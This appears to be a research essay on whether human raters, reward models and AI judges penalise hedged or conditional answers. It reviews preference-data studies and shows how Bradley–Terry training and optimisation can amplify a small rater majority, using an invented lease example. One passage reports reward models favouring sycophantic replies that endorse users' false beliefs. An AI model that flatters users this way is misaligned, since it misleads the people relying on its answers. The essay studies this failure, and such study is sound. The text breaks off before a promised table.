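Writers on AI often state as fact that raters dislike uncertainty. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that chatbots bluff because of how companies train them, and writes that raters "penalize responses that admit uncertainty". The essay includes no count of how often this happens. DeVilling cites a 2020 study for the related claim that raters often prefer a slightly wrong confident answer to an accurate hedged one. DeVilling also groups admissions of doubt with refusals and with answers that have too little information, although raters might have different reasons for rejecting each.

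Zhou and colleagues, whose experiments with the trivia agent Marvin appear in the previous section, counted hedges and emphatic wording, such as "I'm certain", in the texts that raters had chosen and rejected in four older preference datasets. The datasets included OpenAI's comparisons of web-based answers and of summaries, and Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" conversations, known as HH-RLHF. One of the four was synthetic, so some of the labels may not reflect human choices.

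Hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Since every pair has one chosen and one rejected text, raters chose about 47% of the texts that contained a hedge, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. In Zhou and colleagues' pairwise comparisons, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

Raters did not favour emphatic wording either. It was also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), and raters chose plain texts 9% more often than emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty. The numbers also fit the simpler description that raters prefer text with no comment on its own reliability. Only the 8% gap between hedged and emphatic texts points specifically to a dislike of doubt.

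These gaps are small, and raters could produce them without disliking hedges if hedged answers are less often correct. In a separate part of the study, nine language models answered multiple-choice exam questions and were right 53% of the time when they used emphatic wording and 32% of the time when they hedged. At those rates, a rater who judged only correctness, and chose at random when both answers were right or both were wrong, would pick the emphatic answer about 60% of the time and the hedged one about 40%. That is a wider gap than in the real labels. The preference datasets contain other tasks and other models' answers, though, so the true effect of correctness could be much smaller.

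Zhou and colleagues didn't hold length or topic equal either. Their three comparisons are also hard to reconcile. Plain texts beat emphatic ones by 9%, and emphatic ones beat hedged ones by 8%, so plain texts should beat hedged ones by about 17% if only the wording mattered. They beat them by 9%, which suggests that the three kinds of pair differed in other ways too.

None of this evidence measures how raters respond to conditional answers. Zhou and colleagues identified hedges by matching phrases such as "I'm not sure" and "perhaps". "Sign the lease if your largest client renews" contains no such phrase and would presumably have counted as a plain statement.

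### Doubt, evasion and "it depends on you"

A newer method finds the features that matter to raters without starting from a list of phrases. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) applied it to seven preference datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. For each pair of answers, they converted both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. They then trained a small neural network to express each difference using a few of 32 features, and a language model described each feature in words. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen, holding the difference in length constant.

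They also left out questions with an objectively correct answer, such as maths problems. Their results are therefore more relevant to advice than Zhou and colleagues' counts, and hedges are less likely to be simply a sign of wrong answers.

In the table, the change in win rate is the win rate of answers that have more of the feature than their rival, minus the win rate of answers that have less. For example, a change of −14 points means winning 43% of the time instead of 57%.

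| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) | How often the feature occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | +7 | 24% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
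| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | +1 | 12% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 | 12% |

The Community Alignment result is the closest these labels come to a test of conditional answers, because the feature's full description contrasts an answer that depends on individual preferences and circumstances with "a definitive recommendation". With length held constant, that feature had almost no effect on which answer raters chose. By contrast, among the same raters, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points, and offering practical steps instead of advice about mindset raised it by 17.

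However, the feature covers more than conditional answers. It would include "if you hate crowds, go in May; if you want to swim, go in August", but also "the best month depends on what you enjoy", which doesn't help the traveller choose. Raters might like the first and dislike the second, as their preference for practical steps suggests, and the average would still be near zero.

The HH-RLHF result supports the common claim less strongly than it seems to, because the feature mixes doubt with failure to answer. When Movva and colleagues repeated the analysis with different software for representing the text, the matching feature was described as deflecting the question "instead of providing a substantive answer". Raters may reject such replies for not answering rather than for expressing doubt. HH-RLHF is also one of the datasets that Zhou and colleagues counted, so the two results are not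 independent.

The answers in HH-RLHF came from much weaker models than today's. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) reproduces one of its conversations, about eating egg yolks, to illustrate raters' reading habits. The user asks whether yolks are too fatty, and one of the two replies compares them with butter, calls the question awfully vague, and asks how it can help. Rejecting a reply like this doesn't show that a rater dislikes good clarifying questions.

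PRISM's results contradict the idea that raters generally prefer decisive answers. Its annotators started conversations about contentious subjects such as abortion and religion. They favoured neutral discussion and marked down both answers that gave definitive opinions and answers that declined to take any position. On these topics, they apparently wanted the model to engage with the question without settling it for them.

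The preference for unqualified answers on Reddit comes from upvotes, not paid raters' labels. Movva and colleagues found that preferences on Reddit and on LMArena, a site where users vote on chatbots' answers, were often the opposite of those in the other three datasets. A developer who mixes the datasets would therefore train on conflicting preferences about how direct answers should be.

All these effects are correlations, which can mislead. One of the largest is a 34-point penalty that Community Alignment's raters gave to answers emphasizing sustainability, although most of the raters described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. After reading the examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. Similarly, if models often add irrelevant conditions, the labels could make it look as if raters penalize conditions in general.

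### When raters disagree

An average near zero can mean that nobody cares about a feature or that raters care in opposite directions. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues studied disagreement in two datasets where several people had judged each pair of answers. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators used a 1-to-5 scale to score both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs. After setting aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, Zhang and colleagues found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

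They then read samples of these disagreements and sorted them by cause. A disagreement could have more than one cause. The percentages are rough because three of the researchers checked the categories on only 50 new examples from each dataset.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified question | 20% | 22% |
| Amount of detail (verbosity) | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
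| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

In the underspecified cases, each answer fitted a different reasonable reading of the request. For example, one user told the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one reply, the chatbot introduced itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited. An annotator who wanted a character sketch would reasonably choose the first, and one who wanted a working imitation the second. Their labels show which reading each annotator had in mind, but give little evidence of whether either would have liked a reply that covered both.

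Branching answers are usually longer, so raters' preferences about length affect them more. Raters tend to favour longer answers, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagreed about how much detail they wanted. A branching answer's length may therefore please one rater and annoy another, regardless of its conditions.

Length and conditional advice are hard to separate in one MultiPref example. A user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer had 356 words and listed factors to consider, beginning with style. The other had 53 words and said that the choice "ultimately depends on the individual's personal preference". Zhang and colleagues classed the raters' disagreement as one about verbosity.

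Neither answer picked a metal, so the pair doesn't show whether raters would have preferred "buy gold". "It depends on personal preference" isn't a fully conditional answer, because it names a circumstance without saying what to buy in each case. A branching answer could have been shorter than both: "If she usually wears gold, buy gold; if she usually wears silver, buy silver." If MultiPref had included that reply, its labels would have been better evidence of whether raters dislike conditions or only dislike long lists and empty generalities.

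Developers often remove disagreement from the data before training. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues restored them for their study. Even when several annotators' labels are kept, majority voting hides the minority's choice. Both practices lose information about questions whose best answer depends on who is asking, and these are the questions that most need conditional answers.

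The near-zero average preference for answers that depend on the person's circumstances is unlikely to hide two large, strongly opposed groups of raters. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate how much each preference varied from person to person. Raters differed by far the most over paragraphs and lists, with about 18% preferring paragraphs while the majority preferred lists. Preferences about every other feature varied at most about half as much.

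### When raters can see what is unknown

Raters usually see a short prompt and must guess what the user knows. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) gave raters more context. They wrote dialogues in which a chatbot had learned something about a user's tastes, and varied how reliable that knowledge was. The user's preference could be established (stated and never contradicted), uncertain (only hinted at, or put in doubt by something said later), or revised (replaced by newer evidence). For example, a user might ask for savoury food, later mention exploring local bakeries, and then say that she has come to enjoy sweet things.

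Annotators then chose between replies that used different strategies. The study covered 500 dialogues in English, Spanish, Portuguese, Hindi and Indonesian, with three annotators per dialogue. The table gives each strategy's share of the choices.

| Strategy (the researchers' name) | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the known preference (exploit) | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
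| Ask for missing information (elicit) | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check whether the preference still holds (confirm) | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offer options without committing to one (hedge) | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Acknowledge the change and update (recalibrate) | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

None of the five strategies is a conditional answer. Acting on the known preference produces a single answer, such as directions to a good bakery with a recommended savoury pastry. Eliciting and confirming are both clarifying questions. The strategy that Dey and colleagues call hedging is the closest to a branching answer. It means offering alternatives, rather than using words like "perhaps". Their example lists a savoury pancake place and a deli with hot sandwiches and includes a question about whether either would work, but it gives no guidance on when to choose each. A branching version would be "if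 you still want something savoury, try the pancakes; if you've gone off savoury food, try the bakery".

Whether raters preferred a single answer depended on what the chatbot knew about the user. When it knew the user's preference, raters chose the single answer nine times out of ten and rarely chose a question about something the user had already settled. When the preference was uncertain, they chose a question or a set of options 82% of the time. They chose the three strategies included in that figure almost equally often, so they showed no aversion to getting two options instead of one.

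In HH-RLHF, by contrast, direct advice beat clarifying questions. Of the many differences between the studies, two seem especially likely to matter. Dey and colleagues' annotators could see from the dialogue why a question was worth asking, and the replies came from recent models instructed to carry out each strategy well.

The result doesn't show that raters prefer open answers to equally sound single ones. In the uncertain dialogues, the single answer relied on a preference that might no longer hold, and in the revised ones it relied on a preference the user had abandoned, so rejecting it was sensible in both cases. The choices also concerned matters like lunch and hotel ratings, where the user can answer a question at once, unlike the owner whose client is still deciding.

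Still, raters chose single answers only 8.5% of the time, less than we would expect if they disliked anything short of a definite recommendation. Chatbots gave single answers much more often. When eight models replied to similar dialogues without being told which strategy to use, 59% of their replies in the uncertain cases mainly acted on the old preference. These raters' preferences therefore can't explain why models are so direct.

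### Why a rater might not value a condition

The raters in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 mostly judged replies to requests that other people had written. Such a rater has to read a branch about losing the client but gains nothing from it. The annotators in PRISM and Community Alignment rated replies in conversations they had started themselves, and definitive answers had no advantage in those datasets. That might be because the questions were their own, or because the instructions steered them towards questions about values, where people expect answers to vary.

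Raters also read quickly and don't always read to the end. De Langis and colleagues recruited 300 people online to judge 1,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, three people per pair. They blurred the text until the rater moved the mouse over it, to record what each person read and in what order. Participants earned $3 for a tutorial and ten pairs.

Raters rarely skipped words at the start of an answer but skipped more as it continued, especially in answers they later rejected. On average they skipped about 22 words of the rejected answer and 16 of the chosen one. De Langis and colleagues infer that people often decide partway through reading. Raters went back to the prompt in only 26% of trials, although they may need to look at it again to check whether a condition is relevant.

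Where a condition appears could therefore affect how raters treat it. Chatbots often put conditions in a closing caveat, and a rater who stops reading before then won't credit or penalize the answer for them. If an answer opens with "it depends on your client", raters will see the condition, but an impatient one may reject the answer before reaching the advice. De Langis and colleagues didn't test either possibility. The blurred text may also have made people skip more than usual, since some pilot participants complained that it slowed them down.

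A forced choice between two answers also gives raters no way to record that the better lease reply depends on whether the landlord will wait. After choosing, de Langis and colleagues' participants gave a reason from a short list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or other. The list has an option for concision but none for suitability to the user's circumstances, which raters would have to record as "more helpful" or "other".

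### Do the labels record stable preferences?

All of these analyses assume that a label reflects a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question that assumption in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, and adding an "I don't know" option greatly changed the results. They also cite experiments where people chose one option over another but rated the rejected option higher. A rater could likewise give a branching answer a high score on its own but choose a clear single answer when shown both.

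Some people in PRISM rated the same or a nearly identical AI exchange more than once on a 100-point scale, so their ratings can be checked for stability. Ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these pairs. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. That figure is much higher than 20%, presumably because a minority of more consistent annotators supplied many of the pairs.

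Some of the inconsistency was plainly meaningless, as when one person scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another case is closer to conditional answers. A chatbot gave a neutral reply when asked whether the musician Kanye West is a good role model, and one annotator scored that reply 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply could seem either balanced or evasive, depending on which thought came to mind. Conditional advice such as "Sign if your client renews" could also seem either balanced or evasive. If one person can have both reactions, a single label is weak evidence of that person's attitude to conditions.

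Random labels would make a real penalty look smaller than it is. If a third of the labels in Zhou and colleagues' datasets were random, a measured gap of 9 points would mean a gap of 13.5 points among the remaining labels. Agreement between raters is low enough to make this a serious possibility. De Langis and colleagues' participants matched the original HH-RLHF label only 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But low agreement can also reflect real differences in taste, as Zhang and colleagues found, so it doesn't by itself justify scaling up the measured penalty.

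Inconsistent raters can also bias results. In a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The problem persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, so inattention doesn't fully explain it. It is unknown whether inconsistent raters score conditional answers higher or lower than consistent raters do.

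Repeating questions would help show whether each rater is consistent, but not whether different raters use the same standard. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person and actionable to another. The first might always choose the branching reply about the lease, and the second might always choose "sign". Both would pass a consistency test, but a majority vote would depend on which kind of rater the company had hired more of.

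## How could a mild preference among raters become a strong one in a reward model?

Training can turn a small majority among raters into a chatbot that gives the majority's answer almost every time. This can happen even if no rater dislikes conditions, as long as each rater pictures one situation and a majority picture the same one. The lease calculations below use invented numbers to show how this could affect a conditional answer. The experiments cover split votes in general, agreement with users' mistaken beliefs, and features such as length and vagueness, so they are only indirect evidence about conditions.

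### From choices to scores

Most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, published in 1952, which links the scores of two answers to the chance that a rater chooses one over the other:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The left side of the formula is the probability that a rater who sees answers A and B to the same prompt chooses A. The terms rA and rB are the scores, or rewards, that the model gives the two answers, and exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a 1-point lead for A gives 73% and a 3-point lead gives 95%. Only the gap between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the scores until the formula makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

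Suppose 100 raters compare "Sign the lease" with "Sign the lease if your largest client renews", and the prompt doesn't say whether the client has renewed. Sixty raters imagine that the client has already renewed, so they find the condition pointless and choose the unconditional answer. The other forty imagine that the client is still deciding and choose the conditional one. Each rater's choice is sensible for the situation they imagined.

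If the developer trains on all 100 labels, the best fit is the gap at which the formula gives 60%, which is ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap. A small gap can therefore mean either that the pair divides raters sharply or that the two answers are nearly equal.

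Many developers take a majority vote before training, which records the pair as a win for "sign" and discards the forty other votes. A larger gap between the two scores always makes that label more probable, so training would keep pushing the scores apart until something stopped it, such as the end of the training run or other pairs in which conditional answers won.

The distortion is milder with small panels. If three raters judge each pair, and each rater has a 60% chance of choosing the single answer, the majority favours it in about 65% of pairs. With five raters the figure is 68%, and with very large panels it approaches 100%. Adding raters therefore makes the problem worse if the developer keeps only the majority's choice.

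How developers combine ratings affects the trained model. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compared five ways of combining ratings when training a model to be less toxic. Keeping every rating reduced the toxicity score by 0.242, while majority voting reduced it by 0.158. Using only cases where all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039. The ratings did not concern conditional answers, but the results suggest that minority votes contain information useful for training.

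### What the votes leave out

The renewal that sixty raters imagined is an example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) call hidden context, information that affects raters' choices but never reaches the reward model. Their paper, *Distributional Preference Learning*, describes a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The majority benefits slightly, but poorer students miss information they need to pay for college.

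Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference training ranks answers by how often they win against the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count. The rule doesn't measure how much each choice matters to the person making it. In the lease example, suppose the sixty raters think "sign" is better by 1 point because it is shorter. The other forty think the conditional answer is better by 32 points, the condition's value to the owner in the earlier calculation. On average, the conditional answer is better by 0.4 × 32 − 0.6 × 1 = 12.2 points, but "sign" wins the vote and gets the higher score.

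They also prove that no method can always recover the average value of each answer from comparisons alone. If raters disagree only because of random errors that affect every answer in the same way, the vote and the average generally rank the answers in the same order. The rankings can differ when one group has much more at stake, as in the disagreement about the lease.

### From scores to answers

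Developers next train the chatbot to earn high scores, subject to a penalty for departing from the starting model. The weight of this penalty is usually written β. If training finds the best possible trade-off, it changes the odds between any two answers as follows:

odds after training = odds before training × exp((rA − rB) / β)

With a gap of 0.405 and a β of 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the single answer by 1.5^10, or about 58. A chatbot that initially gave the two lease replies equally often would then give the single answer about 98% of the time. This calculation uses every label, before any majority vote.

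Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell derive this result for any split in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025). They report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. The result also applies to Direct Preference Optimization, which has no separate reward model. The table shows the share of single answers after training for a chatbot that starts with an even split.

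| Raters choosing the single answer | Reward gap | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 60% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

With a β of 1, the chatbot would reproduce the raters' split. That wouldn't serve the owner well either, because the chatbot would pick between the two replies at random, whatever the client was doing.

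The same formula gives a rough idea of how strong the preferences in real labels could become. In the older datasets from the previous section, raters chose about 47% of the texts that contained a hedge. If that held for every pair, a β of 0.1 would turn an even split into about 77% plain answers and 23% hedged ones. For answers that depend on the person's circumstances, the Community Alignment labels showed a change in win rate of only +1 point. The same training would give such answers a 55% share, which is still a fairly small preference.

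Picking the highest-scoring of several candidates can have a similar effect without any further training. Suppose the chatbot writes the two lease replies equally often and the single answer always scores higher. The best of six candidates will then be a single answer unless all six are conditional, which happens 1.6% of the time. A lead of 0.01 has the same effect here as a lead of 10.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) tested the link between scores and behaviour for a different trait, agreement with a user's false belief. For each question, the researchers generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The endorsing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several replies and kept the highest-scoring one.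 As the number of candidates rose, the chosen replies endorsed the mistake more often on the questions where endorsing replies had scored higher, and less often on the rest, so the gap in average scores predicted the direction of the change. Researchers could run the same test with 64 conditional and 64 single answers to questions like the one about the lease.

### What would weaken the effect

The 98% figure assumes that the reward model learns the 60–40 split exactly and that training reaches the best possible trade-off. Real reward models learn from limited data, and developers can stop training early, so the shift could be smaller. Errors in the reward model could also make it larger.

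The result also depends on the starting model. If it gave the conditional reply 99 times out of 100, the same training would raise the share of single answers to only 37%. If it gave the single answer 99 times out of 100, the training would cut conditional replies to about one in 5,700. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the extreme case, in which an answer the starting model never gives stays at zero whatever raters prefer. Its experiments with two older models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, showed such a collapse. A chatbot trained on the writing of experts who leave conditions out, as they do in Davies's model, would start out leaning towards single answers.

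A few strong preferences for conditional answers could cancel many weak ones against them. Shapira and colleagues show that, if the formula fits the raters' choices, the average score gap depends on the average log-odds of those choices, so lopsided votes count for more. Suppose raters compare ten pairs of lease replies. In nine of them, 60% choose the single answer. In the tenth, the single answer tells the owner to sign even though the client is about to leave, and 98% choose the conditional one. The average log-odds of choosing the single answer is then 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 3.89 = −0.02, which slightly favours the conditional answers.

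Amplification can help when disagreement comes from rater error, because giving extra weight to the majority removes mistakes. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and that much of this is thought to be random error. If the forty raters who chose the conditional lease reply had clicked the wrong button, a 98% share for "sign" would be an improvement. They propose a training method that controls the variety of answers separately from closeness to the starting model. It worked best at a setting between standard training and full proportionality.

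### Do reward models register a split?

In the lease calculation, a reward model trained on every label gives the two answers in a divisive pair only slightly different rewards. To test this in practice, Zhang and colleagues used MultiPref and HelpSteer2, the two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair. They trained some reward models on the combined label for each pair and others on every annotator's label, then tested the models on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

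One of these models used combined labels to predict the 1-to-5 scores that HelpSteer2's annotators gave. The table shows the average gap between its scores for the two answers in a pair.

| How annotators judged the pair | Average gap in predicted score |
|---|---|
| Nobody rejected the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Annotators disagreed about which answer was better | 1.22 |
| Annotators disagreed, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
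| Most annotators saw a tie | 0.86 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models favour one answer about as decisively when annotators split as when they agree. That is too strong for this model. The average difference between its scores for the two answers was 22% smaller for split pairs than for agreed pairs, about midway between the averages for agreed pairs and ties. But the most sharply divided pairs had a larger average difference than split pairs in general, closer to that of agreed pairs than to that of ties.

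Training on every label didn't fix this. The Bradley–Terry model for MultiPref became less confident overall. The average probability it gave to its favoured answer fell from 79% to 67% on pairs where annotators agreed, and from 66% to 58% on ties. The size of the gap between its scores was still no useful guide to which pairs were divisive.

A likely reason is that the lease calculation uses one pair with 100 labels, while a real reward model has to predict from the text alone whether people will disagree about a new pair. With only a few labels for each training pair, it may not learn what divisive pairs have in common.

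The usual accuracy test can't detect an exaggerated preference, because it checks only which answer scores higher. The result is the same whether the reward model scores the preferred answer 0.4 or 4 points higher. Lambert makes the related point that developers train reward models to classify preferences correctly, which is a different goal from producing a better chatbot.

### Predicting a mean and a variance

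Zhang and colleagues' alternative gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of one score. The reward model predicts a mean, which reflects how good people think the answer is on average, and a variance, which reflects how much they disagree. It treats rewards as normally distributed, so the difference between two rewards is normally distributed too. A difference of less than 0.5 in either direction counts as a tie, 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training fits the predicted shares of ties, slight preferences and strong preferences to the annotators' labels.

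Suppose "sign" beats the conditional reply by 0.5 on average. If the standard deviation of the difference is also 0.5, the model predicts that almost everyone will see a tie or slightly prefer "sign". If the standard deviation is 2, the model predicts that 31% will strongly prefer "sign" and 16% will strongly prefer the conditional reply. A Bradley–Terry model can distinguish these two cases only by changing the gap between the replies.

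The next table compares the models on two measures. Accuracy is how often the model gave the higher score to the answer an annotator chose. Detection is the chance that, given one random pair of answers with strongly divided votes and one on which annotators agreed, the model ranks the first as more divisive. Guessing would score 0.5 on detection.

| Reward model | MultiPref accuracy | MultiPref detection | HelpSteer2 accuracy | HelpSteer2 detection |
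|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Earlier mean-and-variance method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Zhang and colleagues' mean-and-variance method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Predicting the spread of 1-to-5 scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The new method detected disagreement better than Bradley–Terry models without losing accuracy. The earlier method, from Siththaranjan and colleagues, used only wins and losses, ignoring ties and the strength of preferences. The best detection score, 0.648, is still modest, and high variance doesn't explain why people disagree. The answer might depend on an unstated fact, or some people might dislike bullet points.

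The variance can also be hard to interpret. Fang and colleagues prove that if a model learns only from wins and losses, doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all its predictions unchanged. To fix this, they add two labels per answer, showing whether it clears a low and a high quality threshold. Suppose 84% of raters would call the conditional lease reply at least acceptable and 50% would call it good, while for "sign" the figures are 69% and 50%. If the thresholds are 1 point apart, both replies have the same mean, but the standard deviation is about 1 point for the conditional reply and 2 for "sign". In their experiments, they took these labels from other reward models and AI judges, so any bias those had against conditional answers could carry over.

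If raters picture two different situations, their scores may form two peaks, which a single bell curve can't represent. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that allows several peaks. On HelpSteer2, its predictions had multiple peaks more often when annotators disagreed more.

Knowing that an answer divides people helps only if the developer uses that information, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diverse preferences can still end by selecting one answer. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried scoring each answer by the low end of its predicted range. On prompts meant to trick a chatbot into harmful replies, this reduced how often their mean-and-variance model favoured the harmful reply from 30.5% to 20.3%, but its accuracy on helpfulness fell by 2 points. Scoring answers this way might also favour the conditional lease reply, because "sign" is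 disastrous in some situations raters could picture.

### Penalties picked up from other features

A reward model can also give a form of answer a lower score because of what usually accompanies it. Given the error rates on the previous section's exam questions, a rater who judged only correctness would choose an emphatic answer over a hedged one about 60% of the time. A reward model trained on those choices that could detect hedges but not errors would learn a gap of about 0.4, as in the lease example. If conditional answers often contain hedges, they would score lower too.

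Refusals could have a similar effect. "I can't advise you unless I know your finances" states a condition but gives no advice. If raters reject many such replies, a reward model might learn to give lower scores to answers containing words like "if" and "unless". However, *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) found that training on HH-RLHF made a reward model favour refusals more, probably because the dataset includes many harmful requests.

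Length and format would usually raise a branching answer's score. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), reward models and AI judges preferred the wordier version of an answer 60.1% of the time and the version formatted as a list 89.5% of the time. A bonus for length could therefore hide a penalty for conditions. For example, if a reward model adds 0.3 points for the length of two branches and subtracts 0.4 for the word "if", the score drops by only 0.1.

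Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that reward models can exaggerate patterns in their training data or even reverse people's preferences. They examined length, list format, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. The researchers rewrote answers to make pairs that differed mainly in one feature. On these pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so the model favoured features that people, on average, slightly disliked.

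The reward models favoured vague answers much more often than people did, and they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs that tested vagueness. Vague answers made many general claims instead of a few specific ones. This bias could make a reward model prefer empty advice, such as "consider your finances, your growth and your commitments", to a useful condition, such as "sign if your largest client renews".

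Regression is one way to find out which feature a reward model is responding to. Revel and colleagues had a language model label the texts in HH-RLHF for 19 features, then used regression to estimate how much each feature changed the score with the others held constant. They compared a reward model trained on HH-RLHF with an earlier version that wasn't, to show the effect of training on that dataset. Being harmless lowered a text's score by 0.85 points in the earlier version and raised it by 2.09 in the later one. Researchers could add "contains a condition" to the list of features. But if nearly every conditional answer in the data also contained a hedge, regression couldn't separate their effects.

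Rewriting answers can separate the possible causes of a lower score for the conditional reply. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model add one feature to an answer, then rewrite the result without it. Both versions had therefore been rewritten by the model and differed mainly in that feature. For the lease, researchers would need four replies of equal length: one with the condition, one with a hedge, one with both, and one with neither. They could then change the prompt to say that the client is still deciding and the landlord will wait. The resulting scores would differ depending on the cause.

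| Cause of the lower score | After removing hedges and matching length | After stating that the client is undecided and the landlord will wait |
|---|---|---|
| Raters pictured a renewed contract | The gap remains | The conditional reply scores higher |
| Hedges or length | The gap disappears | The gap remains unless the wording changes |
| A learned dislike of conditions | The gap remains | The gap remains |

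The prompt test works only if the reward model uses the new facts, so researchers should first check that it gives a lower score to "sign" when the prompt says the client has left. They should also show people the same replies and facts. If people choose "sign" as often as the reward model predicts, the model has learned the dislike accurately from raters. If people mostly choose the conditional reply, the dislike came from training.

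## Do reward models and AI judges mark conditional answers down?

Reward models give much lower scores to answers that open with "I'm not entirely sure", often low enough to rank a right answer below a wrong one. Recent AI judges seem far less affected by such wording. These tests concern expressions of doubt, and none varies whether an answer is conditional. In the closest available test, an AI judge gave high marks to replies that covered several readings of a question, but the researchers did not compare them with replies that covered only one.

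### Scores for an opening phrase

Zhou and colleagues counted hedges in four preference datasets and also examined a reward model that OpenAssistant had trained on those datasets. They used the model to score 30 common opening phrases as replies to questions of the form "What is the capital of X?" Plain openings, such as "The answer is", averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86.

By the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. In the model's training labels, raters chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. The reward model may have exaggerated the raters' preference, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because real preference pairs differ in many ways besides wording, while here the model had little to score except the opening phrase.

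Emphatic openings also scored more than three points below plain ones, so the model wasn't simply rewarding confidence. Like the raters, it favoured text with no expressions of certainty or doubt.

Chatbots' wording changed in the direction you would expect from these scores. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to say how certain they were, versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 trained with human feedback used emphatic phrases more often than hedges. Earlier versions without that training used hedges more often.

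### Right answers that lose to wrong ones

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) ran a fuller test on five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the research institute AllenAI, and the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had examined. The questions came from four benchmarks covering school maths, exam subjects, general knowledge and a mixture of reasoning tasks. Each answer had a plain version ("The answer is 12") and a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12").

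Fein and colleagues first set out how an unbiased reward model that is capable of the task should score the four possible replies:

r(right, plain) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, plain)

An unnecessary hedge may lower a right answer's score, but never below a wrong answer's. A hedge on a wrong answer should raise its score, because it gives the reader reason to doubt the answer.

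The table shows how often each model scored the right answer above a plain wrong one, averaged over the four benchmarks. Guessing would give 50%. The last column shows the effect of a correction described below.

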